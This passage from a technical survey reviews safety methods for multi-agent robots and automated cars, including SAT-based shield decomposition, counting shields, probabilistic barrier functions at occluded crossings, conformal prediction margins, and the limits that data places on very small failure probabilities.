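When agents see different things, safety can depend on which one has to adapt to the other. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives an example with two agents and two actions. In one state both agents must pick the same action, and in the other they must pick different ones. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designer fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 would have to act differently in two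 states that look the same to it. She therefore has to make agent 2 the predictable one by fixing its action, so that agent 1 can adapt and both are safe.

A real problem has thousands of states, each with several possible splits, and a split that works in one state can leave an agent with nothing to do in another that looks the same to it. With only two splits per state, 1,000 states already allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Melcer and colleagues therefore translate the search into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, for the same kind of solver that computed the single-agent shields. The conditions are:

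1. For every state, the solver chooses one split of the safe joint actions to which no further action can be added.
2. If the chosen split withholds an action from an agent, that action is forbidden for every observation the agent could receive in that state.
3. For every observation, each agent has at least one permitted action.

Any solution gives each agent a table of permitted actions, and every combination of actions that the tables permit is safe. Solvers can handle large cases. For a task with 39,600 states, the problem had about 127,000 yes-or-no variables and took 0.6 seconds to solve on a laptop. Letting the shields also use the previous observation increased this to 5.8 million variables and 53 seconds.

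If the solver finds no solution, a shield may still exist, such as one with a longer memory. The conditions also cover every state that the central shield lets the system reach, including some that the finished local shields might never allow.

The table compares this method with the 2022 method and with a simpler version that arbitrarily picks a split for each state. Starting positions were random in all tasks.

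| Task | What each robot sees | 2022 method | Arbitrary splits | SAT solver | Violations without a shield, per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-Col | Both positions | Shield found | Shield found | Shield found | 0.9 |
| Particle-P-V | Relative position and velocity | Shield found | Shield found | Shield found | 0.1 |
| Particle-P | Relative position | Shield found | Found with one step of history | Found with one step of history | 69.2 |
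| Nearby-Obs | The other robot only within two cells | None | Shield found | Shield found | 113.4 |
| Flashlight, 6×6 | The other robot only if adjacent, except with the light on | None | None | Shield found | 5.1–7.2 |
| Flashlight, 10×10 | As above | None | None | Shield found | 6.4–9.3 |

Shielded agents committed no violations in any task. Nearby-Obs is easier than it looks because two robots more than two cells apart can't collide in one step, so every action is safe whenever the other robot is out of view. The same relation between sight distance and speed determined how fast a car could drive towards an obstruction.

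Flashlight is harder because the robots have to move at every step and normally see only adjacent cells. A robot can turn on a light that shows the other one up to five cells away for one step, but the light then takes several steps to recharge. The shield reduced reward more when recharging was slower. On the small grid, robots with a memoryless shield earned an average reward of 65.4 when recharging took three steps, but −23.8 when it took six. Unshielded robots earned about 83 in both cases, with five to seven violations per 100 episodes. With two steps of history, shielded robots still earned 62.9 at the slowest setting, because they could rule out some collisions briefly after seeing the other robot.

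On the large grid, robots with local shields that used one step of history sometimes earned more reward than robots with a central shield that had access to the full state (57.2 against 16.9 when recharging was fastest), although the results varied a lot between runs. To explain similar results in Particle-P, Melcer and colleagues suggest that a central shield's decisions may look erratic to a learning robot because they depend on things the robot can't see, while a local shield's decisions are consistent.

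### Shields that keep count

In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (April 2026), Yang and Yoshida give each local shield a more general memory. Their extreme case is two robots, called "blind agents", whose observations never change. A shield that used only the current observation could do little more than hold them in place.

The designer instead writes a plan that lists the acceptable positions after each step and ends with both robots on their targets. Software turns the plan into a central state machine, and then into one machine per robot. Each robot's machine tracks all the central machine's states that fit the robot's observations, much as a belief support does for a single agent, and permits only the actions acceptable in all of them. The blind robots learn nothing from their observations, but they can follow the plan by counting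 steps. Using a probabilistic model checker, Yang and Yoshida found that, whatever policy the robots followed behind the shield, the probability of a collision was 0, and so was the probability of having no permitted action. The plan depends on a known starting layout, on both robots counting the same steps, and on every move succeeding.

They also tested two general-purpose plans on random layouts. Both require the next state to be safe. The cautious plan doesn't distinguish between observations, so it permits only actions that are safe in every state the system might be in, which often means standing still. The flexible plan handles each combination of observations separately and forbids less. The 4×4 grids had nine obstacles and seven free cells, and the 3×3 grids had three obstacles and six free cells. Each robot chose at random from its permitted actions.

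| Grid and robots | Sight radius | Shield | Collision | No safe action to offer | All robots reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, two | – | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 4×4, two | 2 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 4×4, two | 2 | Flexible | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 4×4, two | 1 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 4×4, two | 1 | Flexible | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 4×4, two | 0 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |
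| 4×4, two | 0 | Flexible | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3×3, three | – | None | 98.6% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 3×3, three | 1 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| 3×3, three | 1 | Flexible | 0% | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| 4×4, three | – | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 4×4, three | 2 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 4×4, three | 2 | Flexible | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 4×4, three | 1 | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 4×4, three | 1 | Flexible | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

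With two robots and the flexible shield, reducing the sight radius from 2 to 1 made almost no difference. At radius 0, the share of runs in which both robots reached their targets fell to 29.5%, and the shield had no safe action available in 32.5%. In the remaining 38%, the robots neither collided nor finished. Three robots needed a larger sight radius. On the 4×4 grid, the shield had no safe action available in 41.4% of runs at radius 1 but only 2.2% at radius 2.

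Seeing less therefore reduces task completion and availability first, and doesn't cause collisions as long as every robot runs its shield and the model is right. As in the single-agent experiments, the simulated grids matched the model, so zero collisions were expected. Yang and Yoshida also count a collision only when two robots end a step in the same cell, so they don't count robots that swap cells, which would collide head-on in reality.

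The same pattern held for learned policies. Yang and Yoshida trained two robots with a sight radius of 1 on 3×3 grids, using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. Robots penalized for collisions collided less and less often but did not stop colliding completely, while shielded robots never collided. Robots completed the task most often with the flexible shield, whether it was active during training or added afterwards.

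All these shields need a model. For cases without one, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to score the safety of each robot's possible actions from 0 to 1, and permit the actions above a threshold. The estimated safety of a joint action can never be lower than the lowest of its individual scores, so when training lowers the estimate for a joint action that caused a collision, at least one robot's score has to fall too. In the shared-cell example, the network would thus learn which robot should give way. The method reduces violations significantly but doesn't guarantee zero violations, and it assumes that every robot sees the full state.

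### When one robot does not run its shield

Melcer and colleagues describe their 2024 shields as a protocol created "with the assumption that all agents follow it". If one robot stops following it, the effect depends on which robot it is. If robot 1 has the right of way at the shared cell, losing its shield changes nothing, because the shield already permitted both actions and robot 2 still waits. But if robot 2 loses its shield, both robots may enter the cell, and robot 1's shield would not prevent this.

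Assume-guarantee contracts make this dependence explicit. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) puts the agents in a fixed order, and each agent is guaranteed to keep its own safety rule if the agents before it keep theirs. In a convoy, for example, the first car could be guaranteed to brake no harder than 6 m/s², and each following car to keep the same limit and not hit the car in front. If the third car's shield fails, that car may hit the second, but the guarantees for the first two cars still hold. If the first car brakes harder than 6 m/s², the second car's guarantee no longer holds, and the guarantees for the cars behind it may fail too.

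Designers using this method have to find suitable promises themselves, which the paper calls "an art". *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead searches automatically for a set of local obligations that together imply the overall safety rule.

Shielded agents can make unshielded ones more cooperative when they share network parameters during training. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports this effect in a game where five agents could contribute to a common pot, and shields forced between none and all of them to cooperate. The result may not extend to collision avoidance among robots and human drivers, because the experiment measured cooperation rather than collisions, and a human driver or another company's robot shares no parameters with the shielded robots.

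To keep a guarantee when one robot is unshielded, the designer has to treat that robot like the driver in the previous section who makes her own choices, and allow the others only actions that are safe whatever it does. At the shared cell, robot 1 has to wait as long as the unshielded robot might enter. In a corridor too narrow for two, an unshielded robot coming the other way could leave robot 1 with no safe action, so the shield has to keep robot 1 out unless something, such as a shared traffic rule, limits what the other robot will do. A single automated car among human drivers has this problem with every other vehicle.

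## What do calibrated predictions of other agents add?

A car that has to be safe against everything nearby drivers and pedestrians could do may never move. On the narrow street in the Waymo example, no speed was low enough to be safe if a child could run out at the worst moment. A car that predicts what people will probably do has fewer possibilities to guard against, but some of its predictions will be wrong. If the designer knows how often they are wrong, she can choose a failure tolerance δ and let the car take any action whose risk of failure is at most δ.

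At a crossing with a blocked view, a controller that accepts no risk may be unable to move forward until it has seen the whole hidden area, and often a car can see that area only by moving forward. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason for choosing a δ above zero in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*.

### Keeping a probability above its limit

Suppose a parked truck hides the pavement beside a crossing. An ordinary control barrier function needs the distance to the nearest pedestrian, which the car doesn't know. Wang and colleagues replace this distance with a quantity that the car can calculate. Let Ψ be the probability that the car has no collision during the next T seconds, given only what it observes now. Ψ averages over all the pedestrians who might be behind the truck, weighted by how likely each case is. The filter then requires

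expected rate of change of Ψ ≥ −k(Ψ − (1 − δ)), with k between 0 and 1.

This is the barrier condition from the first section with Ψ − (1 − δ) in place of h. With δ = 0.1 and k = 0.2, a Ψ of 0.95 may fall by at most 0.01 per second, a Ψ of 0.9 may not fall at all, and a Ψ of 0.85 must rise by at least 0.01 per second. The approach is called probabilistic invariance because it keeps a probability within its limits rather than the state inside a set.

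The condition limits the car's acceleration. While nobody is in view, Ψ depends on the car's position p and speed v, so an acceleration u changes it at a rate of (∂Ψ/∂v)·u + (∂Ψ/∂p)·v. Suppose a car is travelling at 5 m/s with Ψ = 0.85, and that Ψ falls by 0.01 for each metre closer to the crossing and by 0.05 for each extra 1 m/s of speed. At 5 m/s, the car's motion alone lowers Ψ by 0.05 per second, so the filter requires −0.05u − 0.05 ≥ 0.01, which means braking at 1.2 m/s² or more. Because the condition is linear in u, the filter can compute the acceleration with a quadratic program, as OcclusionCBF does.

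The theorem states that, at every moment, the probability of no collision in the following T seconds is at least 1 − δ. It requires that:

- the model of how often pedestrians appear and how they move is correct, since Ψ averages over it;
- the car's dynamics are known, and the car knows which areas it cannot see;
- the safety probability is at least 1 − δ at the start;
- at every step, some available acceleration satisfies the condition.

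If no acceleration satisfies the condition, Wang and colleagues suggest relaxing δ or k, but relaxing δ weakens the guarantee. The guarantee for a whole trip also depends on the window length T. With T = 10 s and δ = 0.1, a 27 s trip spans three windows, so the theorem alone shows only that the risk for the whole trip is at most 30%. The actual risk should be much lower, because a car far from the crossing is in little danger.

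### The simulated crossing

Wang and colleagues tested the filter in CARLA, a driving simulator. Pedestrians came out from behind a parked truck at random times and crossed at 1 m/s. For each starting position and speed on a grid, the researchers simulated many 10-second drives in which the car held its speed until it saw a pedestrian and then braked. They recorded the share of drives without a collision as Ψ in a table, which the filter used while the car was driving.

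The researchers compared six controllers from five combinations of starting distance and speed. The table shows the results for the start from 180 m away at 2 m/s, where the filter's target was a safety probability of 0.9, and the averages over all five starts.

| Controller | Safe, from 180 m | Time, from 180 m | Safe, all starts | Time, all starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic filter | 0.98 | 26.9 s | 0.992 | 21.6 s |
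| Worst-case controller | 1.00 | 55.5 s | 0.992 | 37.7 s |
| Always stops at the crossing | 0.96 | 34.6 s | 0.960 | 29.9 s |
| OA-MPC (reachable sets) | 0.94 | 38.3 s | 0.892 | 33.6 s |
| TransFuser (learned driving model) | 0.53 | 33.8 s | 0.626 | 22.6 s |
| Cruise control with emergency braking | 1.00 | 32.7 s | 0.800 | 17.7 s |

Each safety figure is based on 50 runs. A share of 0.98 means 49 safe runs, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.894 to 0.9995, so the true probability could be just below the target. For 50 safe runs out of 50, the interval is 0.929 to 1. The intervals mostly overlap, so the test from 180 m doesn't show that the worst-case controller was safer. TransFuser's 0.53 cannot come from 50 runs, since it would require 26.5 safe ones.

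The start from 180 m is also a weak test, because plain cruise control had no collisions there either. The totals over all five starts are better evidence for the filter than the results from any single start. Cruise control crashed in a fifth of its runs. The probabilistic filter and the worst-case controller each crashed in 2 of 250 runs, and the filter took 43% less time than the worst-case controller.

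The controller labelled "worst-case" is simpler than the worst-case occupancy methods described earlier. It brakes for a quarter of a second whenever the estimated risk is above zero. OA-MPC is closer to those methods, and Wang and colleagues attribute some of its collisions to an inaccurate model of the vehicle.

The main limitation is that the researchers computed the risk table with the same pedestrian model they used in the test. The results therefore show that the filter can use a correct risk estimate, but not that a designer can obtain one for a real street. The simulated pedestrians never ran and never reacted to the car. A child running at 3 m/s would cover the distance from the truck to the car's path in a third of the time, so the true safety probability could be far below the one in the table. The tested program also enforced the condition only once Ψ had fallen to 1 − δ, but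 the theorem requires it at every step.

### From recorded errors to a safety margin

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's recorded errors to calculate how wide a margin its predictions need. It works with any predictor, including a neural network that gives no measure of its own uncertainty, and does not need a model of how pedestrians move. The conformal shields described earlier applied the method to a robot's estimate of its own state, but a planner can also apply it to the predicted paths of other agents.

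Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be at each moment of the next three seconds. The designer takes recordings of 99 pedestrians that she did not use to train the network. For each recording, she notes the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position at any moment. The 95th smallest of these 99 errors is 0.8 m. For the next pedestrian, she draws a circle of radius 0.8 m around each predicted position. The pedestrian stays inside the moving circle for all three seconds with a probability of at least 95%.

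To see why, we can add the new pedestrian's error to the 99 recorded ones and sort them from smallest to largest. If nothing distinguishes the new pedestrian from the others, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It has a 95% chance of being in the first 95, which makes it no larger than the 95th recorded error. With n recorded errors and a tolerance δ, the designer uses the recorded error at place (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. A poor network makes the errors and the radius larger but doesn't invalidate the argument.

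The planner then adds the radius to its safety margin. If the car must stay 1 m away from pedestrians, the planner chooses a path that stays 1.8 m away from every predicted position. As long as the pedestrian remains inside the circle, the real distance is at least 1 m. A pedestrian who leaves the circle may be walking away from the car, so the chance of a violation can be well below 5%.

The proof requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. It fails if the recordings come from a quiet suburb and the new pedestrian is outside a football stadium, because the stadium crowd is harder to predict, so the new error is likely to be among the largest.

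### Coverage is an average

The 95% is an average over situations, so coverage can be lower in some of them. Suppose 90% of the pedestrians are adults, whose positions the network always predicts to within 0.8 m, and 10% are children, for whom half its predictions are off by more than 0.8 m. The overall coverage is still exactly 95%.

The 95% is also an average over the sets of recordings the designer might have collected. With an unlucky set of 99 pedestrians, the 95th error is too small. If errors are continuous, about one set in forty gives a radius that covers fewer than 90% of future pedestrians. A designer who wants protection against an unlucky set has to choose a larger radius.

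A robot that can identify difficult situations can use a separate radius for them. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, do this for robots that follow a leader by camera. The errors are much larger when the leader is near the edge of the image than near the centre. A single radius therefore restricts the robot unnecessarily in the centre and can be too small near the edge, where the robot is most likely to lose sight of the leader. They divide the recordings into risk groups by how close the estimated state is to the limit of the camera's view, and calculate a radius for each group. In their simulations, the robots kept formation more reliably than with a single radius.

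Grouping also leaves less data for each group. If the designer splits 99 recordings evenly into three groups of 33, the rule for 95% coverage selects the largest error in each group, so one unusual recording determines that group's radius. Grouping works only for differences that the robot can detect. If a child about to run looks just like one about to stand still, both end up in the same group.

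### When the controller changes the behaviour it predicts

Suganda and Hu assume that the robot uses the same controller in operation as it did during calibration. A planner can break this assumption just by using the calibrated radius. For example, a designer might record pedestrians around a car that keeps well away from them. The pedestrians walk almost exactly as predicted, so the radius is small and the car starts to pass closer. Some pedestrians now step back or hurry, so the network's errors grow and the recorded errors no longer represent the new ones. If the designer makes new recordings, the radius changes again, which changes how the car drives.

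Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by limiting how much can change from one round to the next. Their method builds on adversarially robust conformal prediction, which enlarges the region so that it still contains the truth after any disturbance up to a given size. The disturbance here is the change in people's behaviour when the car's plan changes. Each round proceeds as follows:

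1. The planner computes a plan using the current radius r. In the first round, r is so large that the plan is known to be safe.
2. The car carries out the plan many times and records the other agents' paths.
3. The designer sorts the prediction errors and reads off the radius q that would have been sufficient under this plan.
4. She chooses a new radius r′ that is at least q plus the largest shift in behaviour that the new plan could cause.

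The shift depends on the new plan, which in turn depends on r′. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues resolve this by bounding the shift by κ|r′ − r|. The number κ is the product of two sensitivities, namely how far another agent's path can move when the car's plan changes, and how much the plan changes when the radius does. If q is smaller than r, the smallest safe choice is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

Suppose the first radius is 2 m, the recordings show that 0.8 m would have been enough, and κ is 0.25. The new radius is then (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04 m. Going straight to 0.8 m would have been unsafe, because the designer made the recordings under the plan for 2 m, which differs from the plan for 0.8 m. If the next recordings also give 0.8 m, the radius falls to about 0.85 m. If they show that the current radius is too small, a similar formula increases it by more than the shortfall.

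In each round, the probability of a violation is at most δ with confidence 1 − p, where p is the accepted chance that the recordings were an unlucky set. To achieve this confidence, the method lowers the tolerance by √(ln(1/p)/2n), where n is the number of recordings, which makes the radius larger. With δ = 0.1, p = 0.05 and n = 1,000, it uses the 939th error instead of the 901st, which the simple rule uses. The 5% chance applies to each round separately. Over twenty rounds these chances add up to 100%, so the theorem no longer gives a useful bound on the chance that every round was safe.

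### What the remedy assumes and what the tests found

The safety proof assumes that the first radius is valid, that the planner can always find a plan, and that each round provides independent recordings under the same plan. It also assumes that a small change in the car's plan moves other agents' paths by at most a known multiple of that change. The formula for r′ requires κ below 1, and the proof that the radius settles at a fixed value requires κ below 1/3.

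The assumption of smooth response is hard to defend for people who make yes-or-no decisions. A pedestrian may cross if the car is four seconds away and wait if it is 3.9 seconds away. A tiny change in the car's speed then shifts her position by several metres, so the required multiple is very large and κ is far above 1. The repeated recordings are also easier to obtain in a simulator or a warehouse than on a street. In addition, the plan is a fixed sequence of control inputs that the car carries out without reacting to the pedestrian.

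The first test simulated a car and a pedestrian that had to stay at least 0.8 m apart. The pedestrian moved away when the car came near, and the researchers deliberately used a predictor that ignored this reaction. The car carried out each plan 1,000 times, with a tolerance of 10%. The radius shrank over the rounds and settled near 0.78 m, while the share of paths inside the region and the share of safe runs stayed at or above the target.

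Simpler methods failed to cover the pedestrian's path. When the researchers recalibrated after every round but left out the allowance for changed behaviour, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. Two methods that never recalibrated used a radius of about 0.54 m and also covered almost none of the paths. With the smaller radius, the car's plans scored better on its planning objective but had no valid guarantee. Low coverage does not necessarily mean many collisions, and in this simulation the pedestrian reacted by moving away from the car. A pedestrian who steps out because the car has slowed down would be a harder test.

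The second test used one controlled drone among five others with learned policies. The radius fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after the first update and to 1.02 m after the fifth, while the reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. Coverage stayed above 90%. No method had any collisions, even those without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions in joint training, so they changed their behaviour very little. The test shows that the method can reduce excessive caution, but not that the allowance prevents collisions. It also used κ = 0.6, for which the convergence proof does not hold.

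With several agents, a 90% guarantee for each one is weaker than a 90% guarantee for all of them together. The drone test used the largest of five separately calibrated radii, so any given drone has at least a 90% chance of staying inside its region. But the five 10% tolerances could add up to a 50% chance that at least one drone leaves its region.

### Calibrating a whole team

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) gives each type of robot in a team a single score per mission, which avoids adding up separate tolerances. If three drones fly together and all must stay within their error margins, the score is the largest of their three errors. If the designer allows one drone to exceed its margin, the score is the second-largest error. The drones may influence each other in any way during a mission, because the calibration uses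 only one number per mission for each type of robot. A thousand errors from ten missions therefore count as ten data points per type.

After a batch of missions, the robots estimate the score at the required rank by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer. They can stop these exchanges at any point, but the estimate may then be too low, so they count how many scores lie at or below it and raise it until there are enough. This makes the margin valid however early the exchanges stop, although stopping early can make it larger than necessary.

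As in the single-robot method, the new margin must cover the calibrated error plus an allowance for the change in behaviour that the new margin causes. If no margin satisfies this requirement, the team goes back to its initial, cautious one. The theorem guarantees that, with a chosen confidence, each type of robot meets its requirement in at least a fraction 1 − δ of future missions. The assumptions are:

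- the missions are independent and come from the same distribution;
- the initial margin is valid;
- the designer knows an upper bound on how strongly the scores react to a change in the margins;
- the communication network stays connected while the robots calculate.

Three simulated tasks tested the method, each with a target of 90%. In the first, three light and three heavy drones carried a load together, and the margin covered the difference between the commanded and the actual force. After five updates with 500 missions each, 99.9% of missions met the requirement for the light drones and 96.1% met it for the heavy ones. With a margin of zero, no mission met the requirement. The sensitivity bounds in this task came from mathematical analysis, and no measured sensitivity exceeded them.

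In the second task, teams of three ground robots and three drones moved in formation around obstacles. The margin covered errors in a learned model of their acceleration. Over ten updates with 300 missions each, the margins shrank and coverage stayed above 90%. Without the allowance for changed behaviour, coverage fell below the target after the first update, and fewer robots avoided the obstacles. In a version that calibrated each robot separately, coverage for the drones fell below the target after the fifth update, because that version did not account for how changes in one robot's margin affect the others. In the third task, tracking a moving target, the method again kept coverage above 90%.

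The allowance makes learning slow. Cherenson and Panagou used sensitivities of 9.4 and 10.3 in the formation task, but did not derive them as they had for the load. Each update takes 300 missions, and with a sensitivity of 9.4 it can move a margin less than a tenth of the way to its calibrated value. If the margin turns out to be too small, the team has to return to its initial margin, because it cannot increase the margin gradually when the sensitivity is above 1.

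A guarantee for the team can also be weak for an individual. In the formation task, the guarantee allowed one of the three ground robots to exceed its margin, so the guaranteed coverage for a ground robot picked at random is only 0.9 × 2/3 = 60%.

All the robots in these tests belonged to one team and followed known policies, so the designer could analyse how they react to a new margin and have them repeat a mission hundreds of times. A designer can do neither with the human drivers around a single automated car, so the team method does not solve the problem of agents that react in unknown ways.

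### Adjusting the radius during operation

Adaptive conformal inference gives up exchangeability and corrects the radius after every prediction. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, describe the standard rule before extending it. The controller keeps a working tolerance δₜ and uses the radius that would have covered a fraction 1 − δₜ of past errors. After each step it updates

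δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + η(δ − eₜ),

where δ is the target, η is a step size, and eₜ is 1 if the last prediction missed and 0 if it did not. With δ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers the working tolerance by 0.045, which increases the radius. A correct prediction raises it by 0.005, so nine correct predictions balance one miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over N steps, the share of misses equals

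δ + (δ₁ − δ_{N+1})/(ηN).

If the working tolerance falls below 0, the region includes every possible outcome and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the region is empty and always misses. The working tolerance therefore stays roughly between 0 and 1, and the second term shrinks towards 0 as N grows. This is true for any sequence of events, even if an opponent chooses the pedestrians' paths.

For the same reason, the guarantee concerns only the long-run error rate. After 80 correct predictions in a row, the working tolerance in the example has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, and the radius covers only half of the past errors. If a school then lets out and the pedestrians start to run, the controller can miss up to twelve times in a row before the region includes everything. The long-run rate is still 10%, but that does not bound the probability that the next prediction is wrong. A useless predictor could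 reach the target by switching between regions that include everything and regions that include nothing. Cherenson and Panagou note that they need a guarantee that holds after each update, which online methods of this kind do not give.

The standard rule also reacts the same way to a near miss and a serious violation. Wu and colleagues therefore replace eₜ with eₜ(1 + βcₜ), where cₜ is the severity of the violation, from 0 to 1, and β is the weight given to severity. With β = 10, a miss that leads to a violation of severity 0.5 lowers the working tolerance by 0.295 instead of 0.045. They prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most δ and that the average severity per step is at most δ/β.

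They tested the rule on four simulated control tasks of 10,000 steps each, in which better performance pushed the system towards violations. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, the results for two targets were as follows (a lower task score is better).

| Rule | Target δ | Steps with a violation | Average severity per step | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
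| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −1.88 |

With a target error rate of 0.1, the cost-aware rule had about a quarter as many violations as the standard rule, and with a target of 0.01 it had about a third as many. Its task score was somewhat worse at both targets. However, the standard rule with a target of 0.01 did better on all three measures than the cost-aware rule with a target of 0.1. In this task, a designer could have achieved a similar improvement by lowering the standard rule's target.

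None of the four tasks involved other agents. The proof also assumes that the controller always has an action that satisfies the constraint, even when the margin is largest. Wu and colleagues suggest emergency braking or hovering as a fallback, but stopping is not always safe, as with the car stranded across a busy lane.

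## How small a failure probability can data support?

Most of the tests in the previous section used a tolerance of 0.1, which is far too large for a car on public roads. Even a δ of 0.001 for every 10 seconds of driving allows a violation about every 3 hours on average. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) uses US road safety statistics to estimate that human drivers' failure probability is below 10⁻⁷, and argues that automated cars need 10⁻⁸. At 10⁻⁸ for every 10 seconds, a car would average about 32 years of continuous driving between violations.

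They also reviewed methods that predict how people will move and then plan around the predictions. The smallest tolerance δ they found in any experiment was 0.001, and researchers had tried several of the methods only at 0.01 or 0.05. A designer can set a smaller δ in most of these methods, but the guarantee then holds only if the predicted probabilities are accurate at that level.

### A test on German motorways

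Cheng and colleagues checked this with highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They cut the recordings into 10-second trajectories and noted the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. From the first 2 seconds of a trajectory, a model had to give a region that would contain the car's path for the remaining 8 seconds with probability 1 − δ. They then compared the number of test trajectories that left their regions with the number expected from δ.

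The researchers deliberately made the test easier than real driving. For each test trajectory, they trained the models only on training trajectories that stayed within two feet of it for the first 2 seconds and had similar traffic around them, so no model met an unfamiliar kind of scene. They also gave the models the true lane each car was heading for. They counted a path as a violation only if it left the region within a 2-second window, because a real planner would have made a new prediction by then.

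Models that describe the uncertainty with a Gaussian (normal) distribution were roughly right down to about δ = 0.01. At smaller tolerances they were often wrong by several orders of magnitude, and mixtures of two to four Gaussians did no better. The popular "noisily rational" model, in which people usually choose the best action and sometimes a slightly worse one, reduces to a Gaussian in this setting, so it has the same problem.

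More data does not help if the fitted distribution has the wrong shape. Cheng and colleagues showed this by fitting a Gaussian to 10,000 artificial points and testing it on 10 million more. When the points came from a Gaussian, its predictions were accurate. When they added one kind of non-uniform noise, violations at small δ were about ten times as frequent as predicted. With uniform noise, its predictions were far too conservative.

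Even an accurate region may be useless at these tolerances. Cheng and colleagues equate a region five standard deviations wide with a δ of about 10⁻⁷. In one motorway example, that region reached into the lanes on both sides. Cars occasionally swerve like that, so a planner required to be safe at 10⁻⁷ could hardly let its car drive alongside another.

Quantile regression fits a region to contain a fraction 1 − δ of the training trajectories, without assuming a shape for their distribution. It worked much better than a Gaussian for δ above 0.1, but its accuracy fell quickly as δ decreased, because few or no recorded trajectories lay outside the region. A researcher needs about a million trajectories to observe a one-in-a-million event even once.

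Cheng and colleagues then measured how much more data would help. They called a region accurate if the logarithm of the ratio between expected and observed violations was within ±0.5 (a factor of about three, if the logarithm is to base 10). The smallest δ with an accurate region fell in proportion to 1/N, where N is the amount of training data. This relationship fit the data closely (r² = 0.995) and held on different motorways. They extended it to δ = 10⁻⁸ and estimated that a designer would need trillions of kilometres of driving data. All the cars and trucks in the United States together drove about 5 trillion km in 2018.

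The estimate comes from extending a straight line over several orders of magnitude, so its exact size is uncertain. It may also partly reflect the method. In a version with a million artificial points, the region was accurate only down to δ = 0.001, where about 1,000 training points lie outside it. Counting alone should require far fewer points outside the region. The method probably needs more because the region fits the training points too closely, so new points fall outside it more often.

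### Why the data requirement grows as 1/δ

Cheng and colleagues argue that no other method could scale better. Any method that draws a region around future trajectories, they reason, classifies trajectories as inside or outside. They then apply a theorem from 1989 by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant, which gives a minimum number of examples for learning a classifier. To keep the probability of an error at or below δ, the number of trajectories has to be at least of the order

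(1/δ)·ln(1/δ) + d/δ.

d is the VC dimension of the model, the size of the largest set of trajectories that it could divide into inside and outside in every possible way. With δ = 10⁻⁸ and d = 100, the first term is 1.8 billion and the second is 10 billion, up to a constant factor. If d is large, the second term dominates and the requirement grows as 1/δ, as it did in the experiment.

The theorem assumes independent, correctly labeled examples from one fixed distribution, and it concerns learners that must succeed for every possible distribution. Recorded trajectories are not labeled as inside or outside, so the analogy is loose. The original theorem also has separate parameters for the error rate and the chance of an unlucky sample, whereas Cheng and colleagues set both to δ. If the chance of an unlucky sample were set to 5% instead, the first term would be about 3/δ, or 300 million.

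The requirement to succeed for every distribution matters most, because a designer who knows something about the distribution can manage with less data. For example, she could measure common prediction errors and extrapolate to rare ones. Suppose errors exceed 1 m with probability 10⁻² and 2 m with probability 10⁻⁴. If the tail is exponential, errors exceed 4 m with probability 10⁻⁸. If it follows a power law, they exceed 4 m with probability 10⁻⁶, and she must allow for errors of up to 8 m to reach 10⁻⁸. Both curves fit the two measurements exactly. Her guarantee would depend on which curve she chose, and she couldn't tell from data on common errors which one is right.

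Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded errors to guarantee a failure probability of at most δ. It sorts the n recorded errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, to set the size of the region. With too few errors, that position is greater than n, so the region would have to be infinite. The minimum is 19 errors for δ = 0.05 and about 100 million for δ = 10⁻⁸.

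At 10 seconds each, 100 million recordings take 278,000 hours, which is about 14 million km at 50 km/h. That is a lot of driving, but nowhere near trillions of kilometres. However, the weaknesses of conformal prediction described in the previous section become more serious at this scale:

- The 10⁻⁸ is an average over possible sets of recordings. To be 95% confident that her own set gives at most 10⁻⁸, the designer needs about 300 million.
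- With the minimum number of recordings, a single driver who fell asleep and crossed three lanes would determine the margin around every other car.
- If the designer wants a separate guarantee for each of 1,000 kinds of situation, she needs 100 billion recordings, or 14 billion km.

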